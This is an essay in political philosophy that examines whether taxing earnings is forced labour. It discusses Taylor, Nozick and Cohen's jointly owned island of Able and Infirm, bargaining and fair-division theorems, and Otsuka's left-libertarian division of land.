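Taylor argues that a person can own her labour without owning whatever people pay her for it, because ownership is a bundle of separate rights. Control rights let an owner use a thing, exclude other people from it and transfer it, and they protect her from having the state take it. The right to income from the thing is separate from these. Taylor illustrates the difference with a story about a worker called Andy, an employer called Betty and a warlord called Charles.

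Betty owes Andy ten dollars for an hour's work. As she is paying him, Charles steals two dollars. Betty still owes Andy the full ten, so she has to make up the difference. Charles has interfered with her power to transfer money, but not with Andy's power to sell his labour. The next time, both of them expect Charles and agree on a wage of nine dollars. Betty brings eleven, Charles takes two, and Andy gets nine. Andy now bears half of the loss, but Charles has still interfered only with a transfer of Betty's money. Taylor concludes that a seller's right to income depends on the buyer's power to pay and doesn't follow from the seller's control over himself.

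On this account, a tax on the quarters fans pay Chamberlain leaves him in full control of his body. He may play or not, and nobody tells him how to play. The tax interferes with the fans, who can't give him 25 cents without the government taking some of it. So a person could accept that Chamberlain owns himself and still deny that he is entitled to everything the fans pay.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive ownership of wages from self-ownership. It is less serious for someone who starts from the non-coercion principle, which protects Betty as much as Andy, so Charles commits robbery whichever of them he takes the money from. But it is robbery because the money was fully Betty's, and a defender of taxation will deny that people own their money so fully that they may transfer it tax-free. The dispute is now about who owns money, and self-ownership gives much less guidance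 about that than about who owns people's bodies.

Nozick has an argument that could close the gap. People who decide what purposes your work will serve, without asking you, have a kind of control over you that we would call a property right if they had it over an animal. He concludes that patterned principles of justice make other people part owners of you. Taylor finds something unsettling in this, and borrows the philosopher Michael Gorr's image of people who pay tax on their wages as merely "majority shareholders in themselves". But he objects that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, that the worker had a right to the income in the first place. A shopkeeper who collects sales tax and passes it on loses none of her own money, and if the woman's $200 is like that tax, the government isn't taking anything that belongs to her.

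Someone who simply says that the $200 was never the player's is also assuming what is in dispute. But a defender of the inference has more to prove, because they have to show that the non-coercion principle rules out the tax. To rule it out, the principle would have to settle who owns the wages before tax. It doesn't, because it only forbids making people supply what is already theirs.

Taylor also discusses a version of the argument that appeals directly to our sense of injustice. Suppose slaveholders free their slaves on condition that they hand over 25 per cent of their wages for the rest of their lives. This is plainly wrong, even though the former slaves may work as little as they like. Nozick would ask what changes if we replace the slaves with talented people and the slaveholders with the poor.

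Taylor answers that the payments are wrong because they go in the wrong direction, and that most people would cheer if the slaveholders had to pay the slaves instead. But the slaveholders would then be compensating people they had wronged, which the non-coercion principle allows, so our approval is no evidence either way about taxing the innocent. A better answer is that the slaveholders obviously have no claim on anyone's wages, whereas it is disputed whether the poor have a claim on the wages of the talented.

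Another argument connecting labour and income is that the right to sell your labour is worth little if the state takes the proceeds. A concert pianist who paid 100 per cent tax would keep the right to perform but would have little reason to value it, unless he enjoyed performing for free. Taylor thinks this argument is more promising, but that it also supports conclusions libertarians reject. A factory worker who hates her job would also value her right to her own labour more if she had some land or capital to work with. If we care about how much people's rights are worth to them, we may have to give her some of what others own.

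Faulkner (2018), in *Is Taxation on a Par with Forced Labour?*, argues that Nozick's reasoning depends on a presupposition that, if true, makes redistributive taxation morally acceptable. Moller (2020), in *Redistribution and Self-Ownership*, is more favourable to libertarians. He agrees with critics that self-ownership is the wrong basis for objecting to redistribution, whether it is used to ground property rights or to object to extra work. But he denies that this justifies redistribution, and thinks other arguments better express the libertarian's basic intuition.

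Moller had developed an alternative in his book *Governing Least* (2019). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that it is wrong to take people's rightful property unless the reasons are strong enough, and that even then the taker owes them something. He argues that welfare states often violate both conditions. He also argues that property is a moral notion that limits what the law may do, in reply to critics who say a society may define property rights however it likes to promote equality.

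If Moller is right about property, the woman has a complaint against the tax that doesn't depend on owning her body. But his view is less strict than the non-coercion principle, since it allows people to take property when the reasons are strong enough. An argument that welfare states frequently wrong their taxpayers doesn't imply that fairness never requires equal shares.

### From eyes to earnings

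Much of the appeal of the non-coercion principle comes from cases in which the state uses people's bodies for the good of others. The most vivid is Cohen's lottery, in which people with two good eyes might have to give one to a blind person. Taylor notes that Nozick used a similar example against Rawls, suggesting that the difference principle might require the state to redistribute eyes. A defender of the non-coercion principle may ask how a poor person's need could entitle him to what I earn by using my eye if a blind person's need doesn't entitle him to the eye itself.

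We can move from taking eyes to taxing earnings in two steps and see whether the objection is equally strong after each. Suppose that instead of taking eyes, the state makes sighted people spend ten hours a week reading to the blind. Many of us would still object, but probably less strongly. Nobody has to undergo surgery or permanently lose a body part, and plenty of people who would be horrified by the eye lottery accept jury service or conscription. Taylor mentions that European countries with conscription often offered a civilian alternative, such as teaching in poor areas.

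Now suppose the state lets people do whatever they like with the ten hours and takes a quarter of their wages instead. The woman in the earlier example can choose her own job, and she can replace a lost dollar by earning another next week, though she could never replace an eye that way. Several of the features that made the lottery so repellent are gone, but one remains, which is that other people benefit from her efforts without her consent. Someone who thinks this was the main thing wrong with the lottery will object to the tax as well.

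In his later book *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), Cohen offered a reason to doubt that self-ownership is the main reason we object to an eye lottery. He imagined people who have no eyes of their own and get them from the state. A lottery that took one of these state-supplied eyes from someone who had used it for years would still seem objectionable. He suggested that we may be reacting to a severe interference in someone's life rather than to a violation of self-ownership. If so, we can forbid the eye lottery without granting that people fully own themselves, let alone their wages.

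In *Income Redistribution, Body Part Redistribution, and Respect for the Separateness of Persons*, Mazor (2019) asks why a state may redistribute income to the poor when it generally may not redistribute even non-essential body parts to the sick. He argues against the answer that people own themselves but not their income, a position that Taylor's distinction makes available. He also rejects the answer that body parts are more central than income to a person's identity. But he doesn't conclude that income should have the same protection as body parts, because he thinks a new account of what it means to respect people as separate individuals can explain the difference.

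So an egalitarian who rejects the eye lottery can still accept a tax on wages in more than one way, though each is open to dispute. Someone who finds none of them convincing has a reason to accept the provision premise for wages, but not for a found pie.

### Whether anyone has a claim to equality at all

Some libertarians go further than Nozick and deny that there is any basic claim to equality. In *For a New Liberty* (1973), the economist Murray Rothbard called the whole system of taxation, including taxes for the police and the courts, "a form of involuntary servitude". This is a claim about what the state may force people to do, and it leaves open whether equality would be fair if it came about without force. Rothbard argued against equality itself separately, in *Egalitarianism as a Revolt Against Nature* (1974). There he criticised people who call equality a beautiful but impractical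 ideal, because he thought human beings differ so much by nature that it is not a good ideal either. This argument is questionable, since people with very different talents could still have equal incomes, and it relies on a view of human nature rather than on the non-coercion principle.

The philosopher Jan Narveson, in *Liberty and Equality*, comes closer to making the inference directly. He writes that we have a general right to liberty and "consequently" no fundamental right to equality of any interesting kind. By a right he means something that others may use force to protect. He thinks a right to equality would be trivial if it only permitted people to try to catch up with their neighbours, because the neighbours wouldn't have to cooperate. A right that mattered would oblige the neighbours to help, so it couldn't exist alongside a right to refuse.

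This argument is valid, but its conclusion is about enforceable rights. Narveson says that if egalitarians claim only that equality would be good, their view does not conflict with liberty, since we are all entitled to our views about the ideal society. He also asks whether unfair treatment is always unjust, and whether we owe everyone fairness at all. He would have little reason to ask these questions if the right to liberty had already shown that unequal shares are never unfair.

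Narveson also argues that egalitarians have the burden of proof, because my having more than you doesn't justify sending officials to take it from me. This seems right, but egalitarians may still be able to meet that burden. He complains too that they write as though wealth grew on trees, when even fruit reaches us only because somebody grew, picked and shipped it. He says that anyone who claims an equal share regardless of contribution is claiming a right to exploit other people. This argument is strong for films and groceries, but weaker for land in its natural state, which nobody's work produced.

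Narveson thinks that when people work together, each should receive their marginal product, the difference their contribution makes to the total. A film star should therefore get more than the technicians. But on this view fairness sometimes requires equal shares, for instance when everyone contributes equally. The formula can also break down. Suppose two people earn $100 for moving a piano that neither could have moved alone. Without either of them there would have been no $100, so each has a marginal product of $100, and there isn't enough money to pay both. If they hadn't agreed on a split beforehand, $50 each seems fair. Narveson could reply that this is because they contributed equally, and that equality has no importance of its own. Equality would then be less fundamental, but fairness would still require equal shares in this case.

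Nozick later moved in the opposite direction from Rothbard. According to Richard Salsman, Nozick amended his view that taxation is tantamount to forced labour and came to support inheritance taxes. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick wrote that it seems unfair when inheritances keep inequalities going for generations, and he proposed letting people leave only what they had added themselves. A woman who inherited $300,000 and died with $500,000 could leave $200,000. This falls far short of equal shares, but it shows that someone who had thought hard about the objections to taxing earnings could still judge an inequality unfair even though it arose from voluntary gifts.

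### Rejecting the principle

Someone who accepts the non-coercion principle can give any of the replies so far. Other people agree that the tax forces the woman to provide for the poor, but see nothing wrong with that. They think we sometimes have duties to help people in need, and that others may make us perform them. For example, some countries punish people who could easily have saved a drowning stranger and didn't try. If the state may make a passer-by throw a rope, perhaps it may also make people pay for hospitals, and a tax spreads the burden instead of leaving it to whoever is nearest.

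Most supporters of compulsory aid think that a citizen may emigrate to a country without it, even if that is her only reason for leaving. But they don't let her stay and opt out, although the needy lose her contribution either way. Nozick asks why she may leave if the aid is so important. One possible answer is that the duty is important enough to justify taking some of her money but not stopping her from leaving. We enforce many other debts by taking money from people who owe it, without forcing them to stay and earn more.

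The eye lottery raises a similar difficulty. Taylor suggests that liberals became interested in self-ownership partly because egalitarian principles might, without it, allow the state to harvest people's organs. Someone who rejects the non-coercion principle needs to explain why the duty to aid doesn't require us to give up an eye. They can appeal to the size of the sacrifice, and most of us do distinguish throwing a rope from losing an eye. But it is harder to say how giving up ten hours' wages every week, for life, compares with either.

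Rejecting the principle also gives only limited support to equality. A duty to help people in need may end once everyone has enough, even if some still have much more than others. And although rejecting the principle gives us a reason not to accept the no-equality conclusion on that basis, we can still agree that the conclusion would follow if the principle were true.

In a defence of the forced-labour argument described by the Mises Institute, Adam Moore supports the principle with a case about two people on an island. One could work extra hours to support the other, who can't work. Moore thinks helping would be kind. But he also thinks that the able person has no moral duty to help and that nobody may compel her to. People who believe in enforceable duties to aid will reject both of these claims. Even people who share Moore's view of compulsion might ask who owns the island, because if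 they both own it, the able person can't grow anything without using land that is partly the other's.

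## An able and a disabled person on an island they own jointly

Moore's able islander may keep her whole crop only if the crop is hers, which is doubtful if her companion owns the land as much as she does. Roemer (1988), in *A Challenge to Neo-Lockeanism*, identifies two premises in the usual defence of unequal incomes. One is that people own their labour and talents, and the other is that land and other natural things belong to nobody until somebody takes them. He observes that critics have mostly attacked the premise about talents or the limits on what people may take. Cohen instead left self-ownership unchallenged and used a story about two people on an island to question whether the natural world was ever unowned.

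### Fencing off a beach

John Locke held in the seventeenth century that people could make unowned land their own by working on it, as long as they left "enough and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso. He compared a farmer who meets this condition to a man who drinks from a river and leaves a whole river for everyone else. Cohen thinks the example is persuasive because the drinker harms nobody, and he thinks the drinker's labour has little to do with it. If someone asked what entitled you to the water, you wouldn't mention the work of lowering your head and opening your mouth.

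Nozick's version of the proviso is weaker. He allows people to take land even if they leave very little, as long as nobody ends up worse off than if the land had stayed open to all. The new owner can benefit others in some other way to make up for what they lose.

Cohen illustrates this with a beach that everyone has been using for free. Someone encloses it and charges a dollar a day, but also picks up the litter every night. All the visitors would rather pay a dollar for the clean beach than use the dirty one for free, so the enclosure meets Nozick's condition.

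The visitors could still have a complaint. Suppose a neighbour would have cleaned the beach just as well for 25 cents a day, or the visitors could have taken turns picking up the litter. They are better off than they were, but worse off than they would have been under either arrangement. Nozick's test leaves this out because it compares the private beach only with the open, dirty one.

Cohen develops the objection with an example of two people, A and B, who live off the same land. A gets 10 bushels of wheat a year from it and B gets 8. A then takes so much of the land that B can't live on the rest, and hires B for 9 bushels a year. A is a good organiser, so A's share rises to 16. B has gained a bushel, so A has met Nozick's condition. But if B is an equally good organiser and had taken the land first, B would have 14 bushels and A would have 11. Perhaps B held back out of consideration for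 A. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of first come, first served, which rewards A for being more ruthless.

If B were a much better organiser than A, both might have done better with B in charge, getting perhaps 18 and 13 bushels. Nozick's condition would still let A keep B from taking over the land. If only B could organise anything, A could take the land, have B plan the work for the same 9 bushels, and keep nearly all of the improvement B had made. Cohen counts only wheat in these comparisons, but he adds that B also has to take orders from A. He finds it extraordinary that people who care so much about being in charge of their own lives tend to overlook this.

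Cohen thinks that under any economic system, somebody would have done better under a reasonable alternative. A stricter proviso that counted all the reasonable alternatives would therefore almost certainly condemn every system, including socialism, and he concludes that we should stop testing economic systems in this way. A defender of Nozick could reply that this is a good reason to compare private property only with open use. But the reply doesn't explain why A was free to take the land.

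Suppose B is a hopeless organiser who could never have increased the harvest, and so loses nothing when A takes the land. Cohen argues that even then, A may take it only if the two of them didn't already own it jointly. Under common ownership, as he uses the term, nobody owns the land and anyone may use it without asking. Under joint ownership, everyone owns all of it together, and each needs the others' consent to use it. If two people jointly own a house, one may not wall off a third of it against the other's will, even if the remaining two thirds are worth more than the other's share in the whole. As a joint owner, B could likewise refuse to let A take the land and hold out for more than 9 bushels. Cohen objects that Nozick's argument requires the world to be "very much up for grabs", but Nozick never argues that it is.

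### Ten units of food and a veto

In the second of his two 1986 articles, Cohen imagines an island with two inhabitants, Able, who can produce food, and Infirm, who can't produce anything. Each of them owns himself, and they own the island jointly, so Able may not plant a seed without Infirm's consent. Cohen asks what terms they would agree on if both were rational and cared only about themselves.

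Suppose Able can grow 10 units of food a day, and he and Infirm each need 2 to live. If they don't reach an agreement, Able isn't allowed to farm and both of them die. Able can't wait for Infirm to die and then own the island alone, because Cohen stipulates that without food Able would die no later than Infirm.

Four of the 10 units go to keeping them both alive, which leaves 6 to bargain over. If they are equally patient and equally afraid of dying, then any reason Able has for expecting 4 of the 6 is also a reason for Infirm to expect 4. They can't both get 4, so they settle on 3 each, and each ends up with 5 units in total. The mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining gives the same answer. It selects the division that makes the product of the two people's gains as large as possible. If Able gets x units, he gains x − 2 and Infirm gains (10 − x) − 2, so the product is

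(x − 2)(8 − x)

This is 9 when x is 5, and it is smaller for any other division. For example, it is 8 when Able gets 6.

Able does all the work, but he gains no advantage by threatening not to do it, because he would starve along with Infirm. They need Able's labour and Infirm's consent equally, since either is useless without the other.

Joint ownership leads to equal shares only when the two people have similar needs and bargain equally well. If Infirm needed 4 units to live and Able still needed 2, there would be 4 units left to share, and Infirm would get 6 in total to Able's 4. If the work were so unpleasant that Able wanted 2 units to make up for it, he would get 6 and Infirm 4. Able might also bargain better. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Cohen cites, explained how a bargainer can gain by making it impossible for himself to back down. If Able could commit himself to starving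 rather than accepting less than 7 units, a rational Infirm would take 3.

If instead nobody owns the island at first and Able takes all of it, he ends up with all 10 units and Infirm with none. Infirm has no complaint under Nozick's proviso, because he would have starved on an open island too. Cohen says that Nozick would accept this, and would say of people whose labour isn't worth buying that they may die, but that they would have died in the state of nature anyway. In both versions, Able has the same talents and nobody may force him to help, so the outcomes differ only because of who owns the island.

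### Whether anyone makes Able provide

When the two own the island jointly, Able is free to lie on the sand all day. If he starts to farm without an agreement, Infirm may stop him, but this only keeps Able from using land that isn't his alone, as Yancy kept Zaire from taking half the pie. If they agree on equal shares and Able then keeps the whole harvest, Infirm may demand his 5 units, because the non-coercion principle allows people to enforce agreements.

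A promise to share equally makes this case less interesting as a counterexample, as it did with the business partners. But someone might think fairness requires equal shares even before Able and Infirm promise anything, because they have an equal say over the island and fair terms for using it would give them equal shares of what it yields. A judge could enforce those terms in advance by ruling that nobody may farm the island unless each of them gets half the crop. Able would still be free not to farm. If the island belongs to both of them, the judge has enforced an equal distribution without forcing anyone to supply anything, so the provision premise is false.

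One can object that the equal split is unfair because Able grew the food, which seems to give him a stronger claim than Infirm, just as Beta had a stronger claim than Anna. The objection is plausible, at least if the work is hard, but it appeals to desert, not to the non-coercion principle. Someone who thinks that equal owners should get equal shares, whoever does the work, may be wrong about fairness, but can consistently hold that nobody may force Able to help Infirm.

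A second objection is that Able has no real choice. He must feed Infirm or die, so Infirm's veto limits his options much more severely than a tax on wages limits a taxpayer's. Nozick thinks such a tax is compulsory, but he thinks a worker with no property who must accept a bad job or starve chooses voluntarily, as long as the people who limited his options acted within their rights. By that standard, Able's choice is voluntary too if Infirm has a right to refuse him the land. To show that Infirm is coercing Able, Nozick would have to show that Infirm isn't really a joint owner, which doesn't follow from the non-coercion principle.

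### A theorem about equal welfare

Able and Infirm reach equal shares only if they bargain equally well. Economists have also argued for equality without relying on bargaining skill, by asking how a just division should depend on people's talents and on what nature provides. Moulin and Roemer (1989), in *Public ownership of the external world and private ownership of self*, consider two people who have some right to benefit from superior skill but live in a world where productive assets are publicly owned. They look for rules for dividing work and output in every possible economy of this kind. Somewhat to their surprise, they find that any rule that covers a wide enough range of economies must always give both people equal welfare.

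We can derive this kind of equality from four conditions. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two people's skills, with s₁ at least as great as s₂. Let f be the technology, so that f(L) is the food they get from L hours of skilled work, and let W₁(f, s₁, s₂) and W₂(f, s₁, s₂) be their welfare under the rule. The two have the same tastes.

- **Efficiency.** No possible arrangement would give one person more welfare without giving the other less.
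- **Reward for skill.** The more skilled person is at least as well off as the other: if s₁ ≥ s₂, then W₁ ≥ W₂.
- **Protection of the less skilled.** The less skilled person doesn't suffer because the other is more talented: W₂(f, s₁, s₂) ≥ W₂(f, s₂, s₂).
- **Monotonicity.** If the world becomes more productive and skills stay the same, nobody is worse off. So if g(L) ≥ f(L) for every L, then each person has at least as much welfare under g as under f.

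Cohen reports two conditions from Roemer's unpublished 1984 paper: the condition about skill and a version of monotonicity about the amount of land. Cohen thinks both are fairly evident if we understand self-ownership and equal ownership of the world in terms of welfare.

To see how the conditions work together, suppose that a person's welfare is the food he eats minus the hours he works. Able can work up to ten hours a day and grow 2 units of food an hour, and Infirm can't grow any. If Able works all ten hours, they have 20 units of food, and subtracting the 10 hours of work leaves 10 units of welfare to share. We can work out the division by starting with a different island.

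1. On the first island, 10 units of food grow every day without any work, and working adds nothing. If both people were as unskilled as Infirm, each would have to be at least as well off as the other, so they would get 5 each. By the protection condition, Infirm still gets at least 5 when the other person is Able. Able must get at least as much as Infirm, and there are only 10 units in total, so each gets 5.
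2. On the second island, they can have either the 10 free units or whatever Able grows, but not both. This island is at least as productive as the first, so by monotonicity each still gets at least 5. The most welfare they can share is still 10, so each gets exactly 5.
3. On the third island, the free food is gone and they have only what Able grows. This island is no more productive than the second, so by monotonicity neither person can get more than 5. By efficiency, they must still share all 10 units of welfare. So again each gets exactly 5.

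On the third island, Able works ten hours and eats 15 units of food, and Infirm eats 5. Able's extra food is only enough to make up for the work.

The two conditions about skill establish equality only on the first island, where skill is useless. Monotonicity extends this to the third, where Able produces everything. It requires that nobody lose when the world gets richer, which sounds harmless, especially if everyone owns the world. It also means that Able may not gain when the free food disappears, and someone who believes strongly in self-ownership could reject the condition there. They could say that Able and Infirm should share equally what nature gives them, but that this doesn't apply to what Able grows by his own work.

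The argument also depends on how many kinds of economy the rule has to cover. Moulin and Roemer found that if the rule covers only economies with increasing returns, in which doubling the work more than doubles the output, some unequal divisions are possible, though the inequality is still limited. This restriction excludes the first island, where doubling the work adds nothing. One could reasonably doubt that the right way to divide a harvest depends on how we would divide food that grew by itself.

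Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, proved a similar theorem for two people who divide a stock of inputs and then produce separately. Suppose they have 12 sacks of seed, and one of them grows a bushel from each sack while the other grows two. If they split the seed evenly, they get 6 and 12 bushels. Chen and Maskin require efficiency, equal welfare for people with identical technologies, and a condition that neither person loses when technology improves:

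if u₁ ≤ u₁′ and u₂ ≤ u₂′, then neither person's welfare falls

Here u₁ and u₂ give the welfare each person can get from any amount of inputs, and u₁′ and u₂′ give it after the improvement. Their theorem is that only the rule that makes the two people's welfare equal meets all three requirements for every economy they consider. If bushels measure welfare, the worse farmer should therefore get 8 sacks and the better farmer 4, so that each harvests 8 bushels.

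But Chen and Maskin also show how much the theorem depends on unusual technologies. An even split of the seed always meets the second and third requirements. It can fail the first only when some technologies have increasing returns, because drawing lots for the seed may then be more efficient than splitting it. If there is one input and nobody has increasing returns, the even split meets all three. So with ordinary farms, one could accept all their conditions and still let the better farmer harvest twice as much.

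These conditions also measure everything by welfare, which makes it less surprising that they lead to equal welfare. In *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon raised a similar suspicion about an earlier theorem of Roemer's. He argued that it would beg the question to assume that one bundle of resources is larger than another if and only if it produces more utility. Someone who thinks that joint owners are entitled to equal control over land, and not to equal happiness, has no obvious reason to accept monotonicity in terms of welfare.

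The philosopher Drew Christie was surprised that Roemer could derive strictly equal utility from social ownership, since socialists have not traditionally taken socialism to require it and Marx was scathing about levelling. Moulin and Roemer say only that self-ownership should be respected "at least to a degree". The four conditions above protect Able's right to benefit from his skill only by guaranteeing that he won't be worse off than Infirm. A full self-owner would expect more, so the theorem doesn't show that full self-ownership and public ownership of the world lead to equality.

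### Owning yourself on an island you may not use

Cohen was not satisfied with joint ownership either. Almost everything people do uses some part of the world, if only the ground they stand on. Cohen argues that if Able needs Infirm's permission for all of it, he can do nothing without asking. Able then has formal self-ownership, the rights of a self-owner on paper, but lacks effective self-ownership, which also requires access to the things he needs to use those rights.

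Cohen tests this with a variation in which one person owns himself and everyone else, while the land and other resources are still jointly owned. Suppose that Able owned Infirm as a slave, but Infirm somehow kept a real veto over the use of the island. Able would still need Infirm's consent to grow anything, and equally stubborn bargainers would still agree on 5 units each. If Able could use his power over Infirm to extract that consent, the joint ownership would exist only on paper. Cohen provisionally concludes that joint ownership either settles the outcome by itself, whoever owns the people, or exists only on paper. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to show that self-ownership supports equality, because the veto makes the shares equal and would do so even if self-ownership were abolished.

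A libertarian might dismiss the example because a man who can't move without permission is hardly his own master. Cohen replies that Nozick can't consistently say this. A worker who owns no land or tools can't produce anything without an owner's permission, and has to accept the owner's terms or go hungry, yet Nozick thinks such a worker can have all the rights that people are entitled to. If formal self-ownership is enough for the worker, it is enough for Able, and self-ownership is compatible with an equal division. If it isn't enough, the worker also has a complaint, and someone may have to give him access to land or capital. Cohen thinks Nozick actually defends something much thinner and less attractive than the self-ownership that draws people to his theory.

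The comparison is imperfect because a worker can usually choose among several employers, and in most countries he can walk down the street without their permission, whereas Able depends on one person for everything. A libertarian could say that the worker has enough effective control over his life and Able doesn't. This seems right about most actual workers. But it makes self-ownership depend on how many options people have, and the more the libertarian cares about options, the harder it is to say that taking away someone's last access to land doesn't wrong him as long as he gets as much wheat as before.

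Cohen's doubt threatens the non-coercion principle less than it threatens self-ownership. Able is not free to move around the island, which is a serious restriction, but nobody is making him supply goods or services. Someone who accepts only the principle can therefore accept joint ownership without deciding whether Able effectively owns himself. They should admit, though, that the principle protects Able very little here, since it would be equally consistent with locking him in a hut.

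### Palmer, Epstein and the rejoinder

In 1998 the journal *Critical Review* published several responses to Cohen's example. Tom Palmer, a libertarian writer, argued in *G. A. Cohen on Self-Ownership, Property, and Equality* that Cohen's egalitarian conclusions don't follow even if Able and Infirm own the island jointly. He also complained that Cohen had not answered the reasons that Locke and others gave for rejecting joint ownership.

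Palmer has a point about the conclusions, at least if Cohen meant that rational joint owners must always share equally. They might not, as we saw when Able bound himself to 7 units. But for our question, it is enough that they could share equally, and that someone could consider this fair, without anyone being forced to provide for another.

Locke's best-known reason for rejecting joint ownership was practical. He thought that if people had needed everyone's consent to pick an acorn, they would have starved despite having plenty. This is a strong objection to giving every person on Earth a veto, because one stubborn person could stop everyone else from eating. It is weaker on an island where the only two people can talk to each other. We could try to meet the objection by letting a majority decide, but Infirm would then lose the veto that got him his 5 units. If two able people lived on the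 island with him, they could outvote him and give him nothing.

Epstein, who had defended minimal taxation by pointing to what taxpayers get in return, proposed a different way around the veto. In *The Right Set of Simple Rules* (1998), he answered Cohen with "take and pay" rules, which let people take property without the owner's consent as long as they pay for it. He intends these rules for cases where one person could block everyone else by holding out. Under such a rule, Able could farm the island and compensate Infirm afterwards.

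How much Infirm would get depends on how we measure his loss. He can't farm, so the island would be worth nothing to him if he were alone on it, and a small payment might be enough to compensate him. If we instead measure his loss by what a tenant would pay for his half of the island, he might get much more. Either way, Epstein has replaced joint ownership with a weaker kind of ownership, so he hasn't shown that joint owners would end up unequal.

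Epstein describes these rules as nonlibertarian, and they fit badly with the non-coercion principle. If Infirm really co-owns the island with Able, a take-and-pay rule forces him to supply his share to meet Able's need for food. He gets paid, but the principle makes no exception for people who receive compensation they didn't agree to. A strict supporter of the principle should therefore side with Infirm when he refuses, even though both of them may starve. Most of us would think the risk of starvation is a good reason to let Able farm, but then we have accepted that some needs justify forcing people to provide for others.

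In *Self‐ and world‐ownership* (1998), Justin Weinberg replied to Palmer, Epstein and a third critic, Am Feallsanach, that they had misunderstood the purpose of the example, and that their criticisms would not rescue libertarianism from Cohen even if they succeeded. Cohen uses the example to argue against the claim that respect for self-ownership entails libertarianism, so it only has to be coherent. Weinberg seems right, although Cohen's own worry that Able's self-ownership is merely formal remains a problem for anyone who wants the example to respect self-ownership in full.

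Weinberg also thinks the initial ownership of the world doesn't matter for settling disputes in political philosophy. That is harder to accept in this case. Until we know who was entitled to the land, we can't say who is providing for whom, so we can't apply the non-coercion principle to Able's harvest. We need to settle that entitlement somehow, though perhaps we should do it by asking which property rules would be best now and ignoring what people may have owned before there were any rules.

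### Why the island would belong to both of them

*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, a reply to Cohen in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, treats him as an advocate of joint ownership. Cohen was more cautious in 1986. He said that Nozick must assume the world is nothing like jointly owned and hasn't shown it, which leaves open whether it is. For his own part, he suggested only that nobody has a greater initial claim to raw land than anyone else.

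The suggestion that neither man has a special claim to the island is attractive, but it doesn't establish that Infirm has a veto. We might conclude from it that both own all of the island, or that neither owns any of it and each may use it freely. Roemer discusses a lake where two people, Andrea and Bob, fish. Under one arrangement, they share the catch in proportion to the skilled work each puts in. Neither has a better claim to the lake than the other, but someone who couldn't fish would get nothing.

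The veto doesn't follow from the non-coercion principle either. If Able has no right to farm without Infirm's consent, Infirm can refuse without violating the principle. But if the island was unowned and Able has made it his, Infirm would violate the principle by taking any of the harvest. Supporters of equality therefore need a separate argument that the island belongs to both men, and those who think Able should keep his 10 units need one that he was free to take the island. Someone who thinks the men have equal claims to the island, but doesn't want either to have a veto over everything the other does, could divide it between them instead. Able could then farm his half without asking Infirm, who would own land he couldn't plant.

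## Islanders who divide the land to equalise their prospects

Giving Infirm half of the island might feed him if his half contains something Able wants, but it won't if Able can live well on the other half. The political philosopher Michael Otsuka developed this thought in *Self-ownership and equality* (1998) and the book *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003). He defends a form of left-libertarianism, which combines self-ownership with everyone's equal claim to natural resources. Right-libertarians such as Nozick also accept self-ownership, but they let people take unowned resources with little or no payment to others.

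### Seafront for some and farmland for others

Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, imagines an island with many able-bodied people and a smaller number of disabled people who can't grow food. The disabled islanders own all the seafront, and the able-bodied own the farmland in the interior. The able-bodied want to use the beach, so they trade food for access to it.

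Suppose ten able-bodied islanders each grow 12 baskets of food a week and trade 2 of them to two disabled islanders for use of the beach. The disabled islanders split the 20 baskets, so everyone has 10. Nobody has made the farmers work for anyone else, and a farmer who doesn't want to use the beach may keep all 12 baskets. The farmers also don't need permission to plant, unlike Able, who needed it when Infirm had a veto over the whole island.

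The result depends on the price. If the farmers would pay only half a basket each, they would keep 11.5 baskets and the disabled islanders would get 2.5. Whoever divides the land therefore has to predict what people will pay for it, and may have to give the disabled islanders some farmland to rent out as well.

Otsuka bases the division on an egalitarian version of the Lockean proviso, under which you may acquire unowned resources if and only if you leave enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. For him, shares are equally advantageous if they let everyone reach the same level of welfare. A person who gets less welfare than others from the same land is therefore entitled to more of it. Otsuka considers a weaker test, on which shares are equal if nobody would rather have someone else's, but he rejects it because it wouldn't compensate such a person.

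Otsuka wants to equalise people's opportunities, not how they end up. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Adrian and Bruce are equally talented and healthy and start with equally valuable shares. Adrian works, saves and invests, while Bruce relaxes on the beach and uses up what he has. After a year, Adrian is much richer. Otsuka thinks it would be unfair to take wealth from Adrian to make them equal again, because Bruce would then have as much money and would have enjoyed the leisure too. Otsuka's view is close to luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for some to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own.

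Otsuka argues that we can give more land to people with fewer talents without infringing anyone's ownership of their talents. He uses an analogy to answer the suspicion that giving talented people less land is a roundabout way of taking away their talents. Suppose one person has inherited 100 acres and another 20, and the government owns 80 similar acres. If it gives all 80 to the second person, they have 100 acres each, and the first person still owns every acre she inherited. Taking a healthy person's kidney to give to a sick person would be different, because it would take something the healthy person already owns.

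The analogy works only if the land is available to give away. If it is, officials can enforce the division without making anyone provide for anyone else. When an able-bodied islander starts to fence off the beach, they can stop him. He keeps his farm and crop and loses only a beach he never owned. The provision premise would then fail here too.

### Robust self-ownership

Otsuka wants self-owners to have more than the formal right of self-ownership. In a reply posted under the philosopher Chris Bertram's blog review, *Libertarianism without inequality* (Bertram 2003), Otsuka imagines someone who owns all the world's resources and offers you food if you work for him. The owner hasn't attacked you or threatened to, so he hasn't violated your self-ownership. But Otsuka thinks the owner has forced you to work for him, on pain of starvation, and that people who object to forced labour should object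 to this too.

He therefore calls self-ownership robust if and only if a person also has rights over enough of the world that necessity won't force them to sacrifice life, limb or labour to assist others. This is similar to Cohen's effective self-ownership, but it may require less. A farmer who can live off her own plot has robust self-ownership even if she can't use many other things she would like to. The farmers on the island have it because they can feed themselves without selling anything to the owners of the beach.

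Cohen tentatively concluded that no constitution that respects self-ownership can guarantee equality of condition. Otsuka (2003) disagrees in *Self‐Ownership and Equality*, arguing that robust self-ownership is compatible with the egalitarian proviso "across a wide range of circumstances". The two claims don't quite conflict, since something can be possible in many circumstances without being guaranteed.

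Otsuka himself describes a case where the reconciliation fails. Suppose the able-bodied want only enough food to live on and have no interest in the beach. If they own enough land to support themselves, they have no reason to trade, and the disabled could own everything else on the island and still be unable to buy food. The disabled then depend on charity, unless someone forces the able-bodied to work for them.

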